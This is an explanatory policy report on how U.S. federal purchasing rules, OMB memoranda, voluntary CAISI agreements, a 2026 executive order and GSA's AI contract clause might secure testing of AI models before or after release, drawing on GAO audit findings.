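# Federal procurement and spending conditions as a way to obtain AI model testing before release

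## Federal purchasing, federal funding and testing before release

No general U.S. law requires AI developers to show the government a new model (the trained system behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude) before releasing it. But the government buys AI for its own use, funds research and provides other benefits that AI firms want, and it can attach conditions to all of these. It has long done so with purchases. The Defense Department, for instance, requires contractors that hold its sensitive information to follow cybersecurity standards that no general statute imposes on companies at large. Similar conditions might secure testing of some or all AI models before release.

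Testing a model after release can be too late to prevent harm. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone who has downloaded them can keep them. Even if the developer keeps the weights and sells access, customers may have used the model for weeks before an evaluator discovers that it can, for example, break into a hospital's network.

The government briefly had a more direct requirement. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used a Cold War statute, the Defense Production Act, to require developers of the largest models to report the results of their own safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, according to a client alert from the law firm Ropes & Gray on the order Trump signed in June 2026.

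### Three kinds of test

Suppose a veterans' hospital wants software that turns a doctor's dictation into notes. Before signing a contract, the purchasing office gets trial access to several vendors' products, runs the same recordings through each and counts the mistakes. When an agency tests products it may buy, they are usually on the market already, and a vendor that does badly loses a sale.

An agency may also check a system before putting it to a particular use. Suppose the Social Security Administration already licenses a commercial model and now wants to use it to sort disability claims. Staff would run it on old claims, compare its output with human examiners' decisions, and look for groups of applicants who fare worse. Federal agencies call this pre-deployment testing, even though the model may already have been on public sale for a year. OMB, the White House budget office, requires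 agencies to do it for uses that OMB classes as "high-impact".

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, tests unreleased models for dangerous capabilities. This testing is separate from any decision to buy a model. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a notice of May 2026, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, because evaluators want to know what a model can do, and a model with its safeguards on may refuse to write an attack program that it is able to write.

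Pre-release testing here mainly means testing by or for the government before a developer makes a model available outside the firm. NIST calls this "pre-deployment evaluation". Other agencies use nearly the same term for checking a system before they use it, such as a disability-claims system that has already been on the market for months. A contract that requires "pre-deployment testing" may therefore require no testing before release.

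Federal contract rules deal mostly with the product being offered and the agency's intended use of it. The standard terms for commercial purchases reserve a right to inspect or test what the seller has formally offered for acceptance, which excludes a model still in development. OMB's memoranda and the AI contract clause of the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that other agencies order from, likewise concern systems that the government is acquiring or using.

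### Regulations, contracts, grants and other transactions

A regulation binds everyone in the class it covers, whether or not they agree. An agency may issue one only where Congress has authorized it by statute, and normally it must first publish a draft and consider public comments. For example, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards, a comparison that Garance Burke of the Associated Press draws in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Congress has passed no comparable law for AI models, although members have introduced bills. An executive order cannot replace such a law by itself, because it is an instruction from the President to the executive branch and can reach private firms only through a power that a statute or the Constitution already grants.

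The government uses a procurement contract to buy goods or services for itself, and the contract binds only the firm that signs it. Much of the text is not negotiable because it comes from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing, and from supplements that individual agencies add. The Defense Department, GSA and NASA issue the FAR jointly, with OMB's procurement office in the lead. An agency can also approve a class deviation, a departure from the FAR for a whole class of contracts, without waiting for formal rulemaking. Within those limits, a contracting officer, the official with authority to commit the government's money, settles the details with the vendor. A vendor that dislikes the terms can decline to bid. If it signs and then fails to deliver what it promised, the government can withhold payment, end the contract or claim damages.

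A grant supports work that serves a public purpose, such as a university's research on software security, rather than buying something for the government's own use. The Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1977 distinguishes grants from purchases by the principal purpose of the relationship, so an agency cannot call a purchase a grant just because it prefers the grant rules. Congress sets the purpose of the money and sometimes its conditions. OMB publishes uniform rules for administering awards, and the agency writes further terms into each award. A recipient that breaks these requirements risks losing the rest of the money and having to repay some of what it has received.

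Lawyers usually define an other transaction agreement as one that is neither a standard procurement contract nor a grant. Congress has allowed certain agencies, including the Defense Department and NASA, to make such agreements, chiefly for research and prototypes. Most of the FAR does not apply, so the parties write nearly all the terms themselves. In June 2025 the Defense Department made a prototype agreement of this type with OpenAI, worth up to $200 million. This freedom is attractive to anyone who wants an unusual testing term, since there is less standard text to work around, but the firm is just as free to refuse the term.

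### How the government gets access now

Developers currently give the government access to unreleased models voluntarily. CAISI's first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024, and the center has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports. A spokesperson told Axios that both agreements were "ongoing" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). On May 5, 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

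According to NIST, these agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before public release and continue assessing them afterwards. Testing can take place in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. The TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI convenes on AI and national security, also provides feedback. The notice describes the arrangements as collaborations and mentions no payment. NIST did not announce a minimum period of access, a list of models that a firm must submit, or a consequence for a firm that withholds one. It also did not say how many of the 40 evaluations took place before release, which makes that figure hard to interpret.

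The center is also a weak institution for the whole arrangement to depend on. No statute provides for its responsibilities, including managing these agreements, according to Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Burke's report for the Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also the center's acting director. Two former officials told Burke that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear political interference with the center's findings, while others think proximity to the President could bring it prominence and money.

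Outsiders can now see less of the work. In June the administration told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the President's new order, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The center, which the administration has since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), still publishes on methods. In a November 24 notice, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), it asked for comments on draft guidance about measuring uplift, the extra ability a model gives its user.

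### The executive order of June 2026

The new order followed Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. Trump signed the order on June 2, and the White House published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3 gave a group of agencies 60 days to build two things.

One is a classified benchmark that tests how well a model can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), with advice from other officials, decides whether a model scores high enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The benchmark tests only cyber capabilities, so it could miss a model with alarming capabilities in biology.

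The other is a voluntary framework for developers. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer may let the government examine it for up to 30 days before a planned handover to outside "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get the model early so that they can, for example, strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The 30 days apply before this handover, not before public release as news accounts often describe, and the order sets no interval between the handover and a public launch. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that offered only two would still be within the wording. The order doesn't specify what the government should do if it dislikes what it finds.

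Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what officials can do under section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws. The wording also does not clearly cover terms that a vendor accepts in a contract, though a lawyer could argue that a contract requiring government approval before release amounts to preclearance. The order itself does not attach such terms to federal money. Its only mention of grants is an instruction to OMB to look for existing funds that could support tools for detecting software vulnerabilities, and Trump attached no testing condition to them.

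Early reactions focused on how voluntary the scheme would remain. OpenAI said within days that it would comply, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*. Ropes & Gray warned clients that when most large firms join a scheme, it tends to become the standard by which the remaining firms are judged, and that because the criteria are secret, a developer may not know in advance whether its model is covered. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the NSA director both sets and applies the threshold, and that no outsider is in a position to catch an error. Liu proposed using federally funded research centers as independent assessors and having NIST publish criteria for trusted partners.

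### What has happened since August

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agencies met their August 1 deadline, but that the White House declined to disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. An official confirmed to CBS News that the text was final (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The most detailed account of the August 4 meeting that followed comes from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, where *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) describes more than ten AI companies reviewing the framework behind closed doors. Presidential advisers told them that the government would not, for now, seek voluntary tests of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Although the official had called the text final, participants were still discussing whether they needed another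 meeting to settle details.

The framework was still secret on September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret on October 13, and the public did not know, among other things, which models it covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). So there is no good public evidence on whether the framework has produced more or better tests than CAISI's agreements already did.

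In August, Adam Conner, who oversees technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, had argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework was voluntary in name only. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which made both unavailable to the public. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and launched it broadly only after the administration had, in Axios's words, given it "the green light". Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Both episodes came before the framework was complete, so they are weak evidence of its terms, but they do suggest why a firm might hesitate to refuse. The pressure on Anthropic, however, came from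 export law, not federal purchasing.

Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. The six companies promised to set up internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a committee of the board, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign. Trump called the accord morally binding. The companies have since agreed to form the team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. The auditors have no deadline to finish their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Since each company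 hires its own auditor, the accord gives the government no access to a model.

Nothing public about CAISI's agreements or the June framework, both of which are voluntary, indicates that a developer would be liable to the government if it withheld its next model. A developer that had promised access in a contract would be in breach, and one that had promised it in return for a grant could lose the money. But such conditions work only if the firm wants the money and the official drafting the terms has legal authority to ask for access to a model that the government may have no plans to buy.

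## What the White House budget office tells agencies to test

Officials who draft the terms of federal AI purchases work from instructions that OMB sends to all agencies. Five OMB memoranda are relevant here. In 2024, under President Biden, OMB issued one on how agencies use AI and another on how they buy it. In April 2025, under President Trump, it replaced each with a new one, and that December it added a fifth on political bias in language models. Officials refer to the memoranda by fiscal year and number, so M-24-10 is the tenth of fiscal year 2024.

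### The 2024 memoranda

OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10, March 2024) covered agencies' own use of AI. Its strictest rules applied to "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI, meaning systems whose output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action that affects people's safety or rights. Before using such a system, an agency had to test it in conditions as close as possible to actual use. If the results did not show that the system would deliver its expected benefits at an acceptable risk, the agency was not supposed to use it.

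Agencies were responsible for the testing. They often cannot see a commercial model's code or weights, so OMB let them query the service and study the answers, or give evaluation data to the vendor and get the results back. A reviewer who had not been directly involved in developing the system, such as the agency's chief AI officer or an oversight board, then had to examine the results. Agencies had to test again at least once a year and after any significant change. For rights-impacting uses, they also had to find out whether the system performed worse for some demographic groups.

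Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to comply or stop using any system that did not. OMB could grant one extension of up to a year. An agency's chief AI officer could also waive a requirement for a particular system after determining in writing that compliance would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer had to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days but did not need OMB's approval.

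In September 2024, OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-24-18) extended these duties to purchasing. When an agency bought AI for a rights-impacting or safety-impacting use, the contract had to give the agency enough access and time to test the system in a real-world context. Others could do this testing on the agency's behalf or under an agreement with it. For facial recognition, OMB advised agencies to have vendors submit their systems to NIST's evaluation programs where practicable. Such a contract uses a purchase to send a product to a central government tester, and a similar contract might one day send language models to CAISI. But OMB did not ask vendors to submit the product before selling it to anyone else.

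M-24-18 also had rules for generative AI that an agency bought for general use across several of its offices, such as a chatbot for all staff. The contract had to require the vendor to document its pre-deployment tests, the results of any red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and the steps it took to fix the problems found. OMB encouraged agencies to ask for results on a list of risks that included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information. Agencies could accept documentation from the U.S. AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) as part of this evidence.

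These rules were the closest OMB came to pre-release testing in the 2024 and April 2025 memoranda. A developer that had let the institute examine an unreleased model could have reused the institute's record to help win federal business, which would have been a commercial reward for volunteering. But OMB asked only for documents about tests, and a vendor could supply them without ever showing the government an unreleased model. The rules also had almost no time to work, because for most generative AI contracts they applied only where the agency invited bids on or after March 23, 2025, and OMB rescinded the memorandum eleven days later.

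### The replacement rules on use

The Trump administration's replacements are both dated April 3, 2025. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, covers use, and OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, covers purchasing. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* describes them as largely continuing earlier policy. A law review article, *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), likewise treats the Biden and Trump memoranda on use as the same kind of tool, "intermediate instruments" that turn high-level principles into procedures. Continuity is a fair description for tests of how well a system does an agency's work, but less fair for tests of what a model could do if misused, because the new memoranda dropped the requirement to document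 red-teaming.

In M-25-21, OMB merged the two earlier categories into one, "high-impact AI". It covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, someone's civil rights, access to housing or credit, health or safety. OMB presumes that a long list of uses qualify, including traffic control, identifying criminal suspects and deciding benefit claims. An official who thinks a listed use falls outside the definition must explain why in writing to the chief AI officer, who can overrule them. Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could decide this, and had to support the decision with a documented risk assessment.

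Before a high-impact use begins, the agency must test the system in a way that reflects "expected real-world outcomes" and prepare a plan to reduce the risks. An agency without access to the model itself can still test it by querying the service or sending data to the vendor. The agency must also complete an impact assessment, which includes comments from an internal reviewer who did not help develop the system and the signature of the person accepting the risk. OMB gave agencies a year, until April 2026, to document that they were following these practices, and they must safely discontinue any high-impact use that does not comply.

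Chief AI officers can still grant waivers, on grounds OMB copied almost word for word from M-24-10. They must recertify each waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary of it. OMB added an exemption for pilot programs. If a program is "of limited scale and duration" and the chief AI officer certifies it, the agency must follow the testing rules only where practicable. OMB set no maximum number of months or of people affected, so an agency could use a lightly tested system on real claimants for some time.

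### Testing under section 4 of M-25-22

Section 4 covers a purchase from planning to the end of the contract. During planning, the agency must identify the uses it can reasonably foresee and decide, as far as practicable, whether any of them is likely to be high-impact. It should seek demonstrations and tests in conditions that closely resemble its own. When it evaluates proposals, it "must, to the greatest extent practicable, test proposed solutions" to understand what each can and cannot do. In M-24-18, OMB had asked agencies to compare products empirically when buying generative AI for general use. The newer testing duty applies to every AI purchase under M-25-22.

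M-25-22 has no waiver procedure, and an official who decides that a test is not "practicable" does not have to record the reason or tell OMB. A purchasing office with a deadline and no data scientist could easily make that decision.

The contract must also, where applicable, let the agency regularly evaluate the system's performance, risks and effectiveness, for instance every quarter. For independent evaluations, the agency must use data it has defined itself. The data should be as similar as possible to what the system will handle in use, and the vendor should not have access to it. OMB explains in M-25-21 that a model trained on the test data can look accurate in the test and then do worse in practice. One of the memo's fallback methods, in which the agency sends its evaluation data to the vendor, creates this risk, so an agency that uses it would need new data for the next test.

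Vendors must also provide "the access and time necessary" for the agency to complete its independent evaluation. OMB does not specify how much access that is or set a minimum number of days. For a benefits agency, an ordinary account with a generous usage limit might be enough. An evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities may need a version with the safeguards removed, as CAISI often gets, but OMB does not mention such versions or the model's weights. A contracting officer who wants more than ordinary access therefore has to negotiate for it. The agency can instead let the vendor run the tests "when most appropriate", provided the agency monitors them closely and gets results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable.

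The contract must describe the vendor's testing and validation procedures. It must not stop the agency from "internally disclosing" how the vendor tests or what the results were. OMB's earlier memo, M-24-18, protected agencies' freedom to disclose their own testing and its results, and did not use the word "internally". M-25-22 does not define "internally", so an agency that finds a serious fault might not know whether it can tell other agencies that use the same model.

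OMB's guidance on model updates is weaker. A vendor that hosts its own model can replace it at any time, so an agency may end up using a different model from the one it tested. OMB encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before the vendor deploys it, or that the vendor go back to the old version if the new one falls short. Agencies "should consider, where relevant", requiring vendors to notify them before adding new AI features or components. M-24-18 had advised agencies simply to require this notice. OMB describes the newer, softer advice as "required by Section 3(g)", but that section is about a shared library of purchasing materials, so the reference doesn't strengthen the advice.

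An agency that took up both suggestions would have the right to insist on a satisfactory test before a new version entered its own systems, but the developer might have released that version to everyone else weeks earlier. OMB's passage on new features does tell agencies to make sure "prior to release" that M-25-21's requirements will be followed, but in context this most naturally means the release of a feature into the system the agency is using.

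The table compares the two administrations' rules on testing.

| Subject | 2024 (Biden) | 2025 (Trump) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before the agency's own use | Required for safety- or rights-impacting AI | Required for high-impact AI | Survived |
| Waiver by the chief AI officer | Allowed | Allowed, and pilots are exempt | Survived, with a new exemption |
| Testing of competing proposals | Empirical comparison for general-use generative AI | Required for all covered purchases, where practicable | Extended |
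| Contract right to access and time for testing | Required for safety- or rights-impacting AI | Required in AI contracts generally, where applicable | Extended |
| Test for worse performance across demographic groups | Required for rights-impacting AI | No separate requirement | Dropped |
| Notice of new AI features | Agencies should require it | Agencies should consider requiring it | Weakened |
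| Vendor's red-teaming results | Required for general-use generative AI | No requirement | Dropped |

### The December 2025 memorandum on "unbiased AI"

The fifth memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, 2025), implements Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which Trump signed on July 23, 2025. The memorandum applies the order's two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, to the large language models that agencies buy. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to revise their purchasing policies to match, according to *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring.

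A firm seeking a government contract has to measure political bias in its model and disclose it, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts to measure their model's political bias*. This requirement tests the model itself rather than a particular use of it. A benefits agency might otherwise never ask how a chatbot answers political questions. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticizes the reliance on vendors' evaluations of themselves and also finds the scrutiny of existing contracts weak. The first criticism is serious because a vendor that picks its own questions can pick ones that its model handles well.

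The consequences for vendors look stronger than those in the earlier memoranda. Fiddler AI's *What OMB M-26-04 Means for Federal Agencies Deploying AI* describes compliance as material to a vendor's eligibility and payment, and reports that agencies can terminate a contract over a violation. Fiddler sells software for monitoring AI, so it has an interest in making the rules sound demanding. M-26-04 is a partial precedent because it shows OMB using purchasing to obtain information about a model's general behavior. The information concerns politics, and OMB wants it from firms that seek federal contracts, not from every firm about to release a model. The memorandum expires on December 11, 2027 unless OMB's director acts, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*.

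### Whom the memoranda bind, and what they leave out

OMB's memoranda give instructions to agencies, not vendors. M-24-18 states that it "does not create rights or obligations for contractors or the public", and M-25-21 states that it governs "only agencies' own use of AI". A vendor has to give an agency time and access for testing only if it has signed a contract that requires them. If the contracting officer leaves out that requirement, the officer has not followed OMB's instructions, but the vendor is not in breach of the contract.

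Two statutes support the memoranda on use and purchasing. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, and it requires agencies to publish plans for following that guidance every two years until 2036. The Advancing American AI Act, passed in 2022 as part of the annual defense bill, directs OMB to develop a way to ensure that AI contracts align with the guidance. OMB cites this second act as a basis for M-25-22. Both acts concern AI that the government itself uses or buys, and OMB does not claim that they let it control what developers release. They do not settle whether the President could demand more under a separate power over purchasing.

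Several exemptions cover cases in which testing for dangerous capabilities would be especially valuable. M-25-21 and M-25-22 do not apply to AI in national security systems, such as those for military command or intelligence work, which other policies cover. The purchasing rules in M-25-22 do not apply to intelligence agencies at all. Research is also mostly exempt, unless its purpose is to develop a particular AI application for the agency. For example, if a federal laboratory bought a powerful model for basic research on proteins, M-25-22 would not require the laboratory to test it first.

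OMB also excludes agencies' work on AI testing methods meant for the public or the government as a whole, such as general red-teaming methods. CAISI does a good deal of this kind of work. The memoranda neither prevent it nor require a purchasing agency to use it.

Common commercial products with embedded AI are exempt as well. To decide whether a product qualifies, agencies should consider whether it is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial purposes other than AI. An ordinary word processor that suggests spellings is exempt. If an agency buys the same kind of software mainly for its AI functions, M-25-22 probably applies. The memo does not apply when a contractor chooses to use AI incidentally, for example to help draft a report that the agency ordered.

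### A chatbot for benefits decisions

Suppose a developer releases a chatbot in January, and in July a federal agency decides to buy it to judge applications for emergency housing payments. The memoranda did not require anyone in government to look at the model during the six months the public was already using it.

M-25-22 applies because the agency is buying the chatbot. The chatbot is widely available, but AI is its main purpose, so the exemption for common commercial products does not apply. OMB presumes that AI used to decide benefit claims is high-impact, and the agency should tell bidders this where practicable. While comparing proposals, the agency runs each product on a few thousand old applications that it has kept from the vendors and for which it already knows the correct decisions. If the chatbot wrongly rejects many applicants with irregular incomes, the agency can choose a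 competitor, or ask the vendor to fix the problem and test again.

If the agency buys the chatbot, it negotiates terms for access and regular evaluation. M-25-21 also requires pre-deployment testing and an impact assessment before the system handles its first real applicant's case, which might be in November, ten months after the chatbot's release. Agency staff may have only the access that any paying customer has, in which case they submit test applications and record the answers. The chief AI officer could waive the testing on the grounds described above, or certify a limited pilot.

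If the agency instead used the chatbot only to correct the grammar of its letters, the output would no longer be a principal basis for a decision about benefits, so the special tests for high-impact AI would probably not apply. The model is equally capable in both cases, but OMB's testing requirements depend on how the agency uses it.

The following January, the developer releases a much more capable version. If the agency asked for notice and a performance test, it can avoid using the new version on housing applications until staff have checked it. But its contract gives the agency no control over the public launch. An excellent score on housing applications also wouldn't show whether the new version could help someone break into a hospital's network.

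The agency would have to test an unreleased model, where practicable, only if the vendor offered it one, because the duty to test covers whatever AI system a vendor proposes. Even then, the early test would depend on the vendor's choice and would still be about housing applications.

### How agencies have carried out the rules

The best evidence on how agencies buy AI in practice comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. For *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026), GAO auditors examined 13 AI acquisitions in depth: four each at the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security, three at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), and two at GSA. They read 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed officials at those four agencies and the Commerce Department.

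GAO chose the cases for variety, so the results do not show how common a problem is across the government. They also do not show whether OMB's rules have worked, because the newest of the 44 contracts dates from February 2025, two months before OMB issued M-25-22. The results can still show what problems those rules would have to solve.

Officials at all five agencies had trouble deciding how to test AI, both before and after signing a contract. NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal tests do not yet exist because AI services are so varied and complex. Many agencies also lack the people to do the work. VA staff working on a system to help process veterans' claims struggled to set criteria for comparing vendors because they had too little technical expertise.

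The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help local communities write plans for reducing damage from natural disasters. It could not negotiate a new contract in time to meet its deadlines, so it ordered through an existing one, which limited the AI terms it could add. Officials told GAO that they therefore could not require the vendor to test the system after the award. FEMA has since retired the system. Other agencies could face the same problem, because the administration is steering them towards existing government-wide contracts to save time and money. If those contracts lack a good testing term, agencies ordering through them may be unable to add one.

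Other teams did better by making testing part of the buying process. The officials behind Maven, a military system that searches images for possible targets, awarded small contracts to several vendors and tested their products before committing to larger purchases. GSA runs performance tests on the models in USAi, its chatbot service for agencies, and repeats them on new versions, partly to see whether the new versions justify their often much higher prices. OMB encourages this retesting but does not require it.

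GAO's main finding was that none of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its AI purchases. In M-25-22, OMB told GSA to build an online repository where agencies could share materials such as standard contract language. Officials at all four agencies told GAO they were not prepared to contribute, because their own policies did not require them to collect such lessons. GAO concluded that the agencies were missing chances to pass on good contract terms, including terms on testing. In another FEMA case, staff learned that a model for assessing disaster damage from aerial images confused different types of dwelling, but they did not record this for colleagues who might use the same contract.

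GAO looked at policies in effect in September 2025, three months before OMB's deadline for updating them, so some agencies may have improved since. GAO recommended that each of the four agencies require its officials to collect these lessons and submit them to the repository. All four agreed, and Homeland Security planned to finish its changes by July 2026.

The report's summary of M-25-22 also lists testing before the award among the things that agencies "are encouraged" to do, although OMB wrote that they "must" do it to the greatest extent practicable. A hurried contracting officer could also read the requirement as optional.

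Practice is uneven partly because of how OMB designed the system. The Federation of American Scientists argues that M-25-21 gives agencies more discretion than its predecessor and so makes consistent implementation harder. Some officials would welcome less discretion. Staff at all the agencies in GAO's study said vetted contract terms would help, and those working on VA's claims system wanted standard language for the whole government, at least on information security. GSA's contract clause is one attempt to provide standard language for AI more broadly.

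## Testing rights in agency contract rules

GSA wrote its AI clause (552.239-7001 in its supplement to the FAR) for contracts that other agencies order from. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that these include the Federal Supply Schedule, GSA's large catalogue of pre-negotiated commercial contracts. If a Schedule contract already contains a right to test, an agency in FEMA's position, with a close deadline and no time to negotiate, gets that right by placing an order.

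The clause went through three versions in under seven months. GSA issued the first draft on March 6, 2026, with a routine update to the Schedule, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. Contractors objected, and GSA postponed the clause. GSA published the second draft, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), in the Federal Register on June 17, with comments due by August 3.

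GSA issued the final text on September 28 as a class deviation. Contracting officers could use it immediately and had to use it in new contracts from October 19 (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, in the trade publication FedScoop). They may also add it to existing contracts. GSA still plans a formal rulemaking with public comment but has announced no date. The deviation stays in force until GSA finishes the rulemaking or withdraws the deviation.

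### What the March draft let agencies test

The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gave the government the right to run automated tests on a contractor's system at any time, using its own benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring method. The government could measure bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chose. The contractor had to supply tools and interfaces for running the tests.

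Suppose the Department of Labor had bought a chatbot that answers employers' questions about overtime. Each month a script could run the same 3,000 questions through it overnight and score the answers. If accuracy fell from 94% to 81%, staff would know that something had changed, even if the vendor had not announced a new version. The department could send the vendor the results and suspend the chatbot until the vendor fixed the problem.

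GSA also treated the benchmarks as government data, so the contractor could not train a model on them and the government did not have to reveal the questions or its scoring method. This secrecy keeps a vendor from preparing its product for the test, a practice OMB also tries to prevent in M-25-22. But a vendor that got a poor score for bias would have had no way to check whether the test was fair.

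The tests were to examine the system "as deployed and configured for government users", including any filters and instructions the vendor had placed around the model. They would therefore show little about what the model could do without its safeguards. The March draft prohibited refusals based on the vendor's own discretionary policies, an issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over "any lawful use". But GSA added that vendors did not have to retrain a model or alter its weights to comply, so a model trained to refuse would probably have kept refusing.

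Before retiring or replacing a model an agency was using, the contractor had to make a reasonable effort to give the agency access to the successor while the old model was still running. This overlap was to last at least 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one. If the contractor found that a change had materially increased bias, weakened safeguards or made answers less truthful, it had to tell the government within seven days and explain how it had evaluated the change.

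Contractors had to provide documentation on request, such as a system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities, risks and test results). GSA asked only for "existing commercial documentation", so contractors did not have to run new tests to meet this requirement.

The parties to an individual order could revise some paragraphs of the March draft, including the one on successor models but not the one on benchmarks. An agency with enough bargaining power could have asked for earlier or longer access, and a vendor could have asked to provide less.

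### Which terms survived

Most of these terms are in the final clause, some in a weaker form. GSA did not expect to publish a line-by-line comparison, but Will quotes several of the main provisions. Zava (2026), a technology blogger, summarizes others in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* and recommends that private companies copy parts of the clause into their own contracts.

| Subject | March 2026 draft | Final clause |
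|---|---|---|
| Government's own automated tests | Allowed on the deployed system | Allowed on the deployed system |
| Tools for running the tests | Contractor must provide them | Contractor must make best efforts to provide them |
| Access to a successor model | Reasonable effort to give 30 or 15 days | Same, but weaker if another firm controls the old model's retirement |
| Notice of harmful changes | Within seven days of identifying them | Within seven days of identifying them |
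| Suspension of use | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Liability for decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs, with no cap | At most 25% of the affected order |
| Kinds of AI covered | AI capabilities in general | Large language models and products that materially rely on them |

The right to run benchmarks changed least. According to Alston & Bird, GSA kept it in the June draft, along with the government's freedom not to disclose the tests. But the weaker duty to provide tools could make testing harder. A chatbot built for people to type into may have no convenient way for a script to submit thousands of questions, and a vendor could now say it tried to add one and failed. Zava advises buyers to try the testing route during a pilot, because a separate demonstration version may behave differently from the service they will use.

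The final clause broadened the government's power to suspend use of a model. Both GSA drafts tied suspension to performance problems, but the final clause lets an agency stop using a model without citing a failed test. The suspension covers only the agency's own use, so the vendor can still sell the same model to everyone else.

The financial penalty became more predictable. Under the March draft, a contractor that lost its contract for breaching the "unbiased AI principles" would have had to pay the reasonable costs of decommissioning its system, with no cap. In June, GSA left a blank for the contracting officer to fill in with a percentage. Under the final cap, a contractor terminated for cause on a $2 million order would owe at most $500,000 for decommissioning.

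In June, GSA also exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains. Will's account of the final changes does not say whether GSA kept the exemption. The exemption does not necessarily limit testing, because a vendor could refuse to explain how its model works and still have to let an agency run benchmarks on it.

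None of the testing terms reported from the final clause gives the government a developer's model weights. The March draft expressly left ownership of the base model with the contractor or its supplier. The final clause lists "fine-tuned model weights", which are versions adapted for the government, among the things the contractor must delete when the contract ends.

The final clause has narrower coverage, according to the law firm Wiley's October 13 client alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It applies when the government buys a chatbot, an agent or another product in which a language model is a material feature, and the model handles government data. It would therefore not cover a system that only recognizes storm damage in photographs, or a specialized protein-design model that did not rely on a language model, even though such a model could be dangerous if misused.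 An agency could still negotiate testing rights over these products separately.

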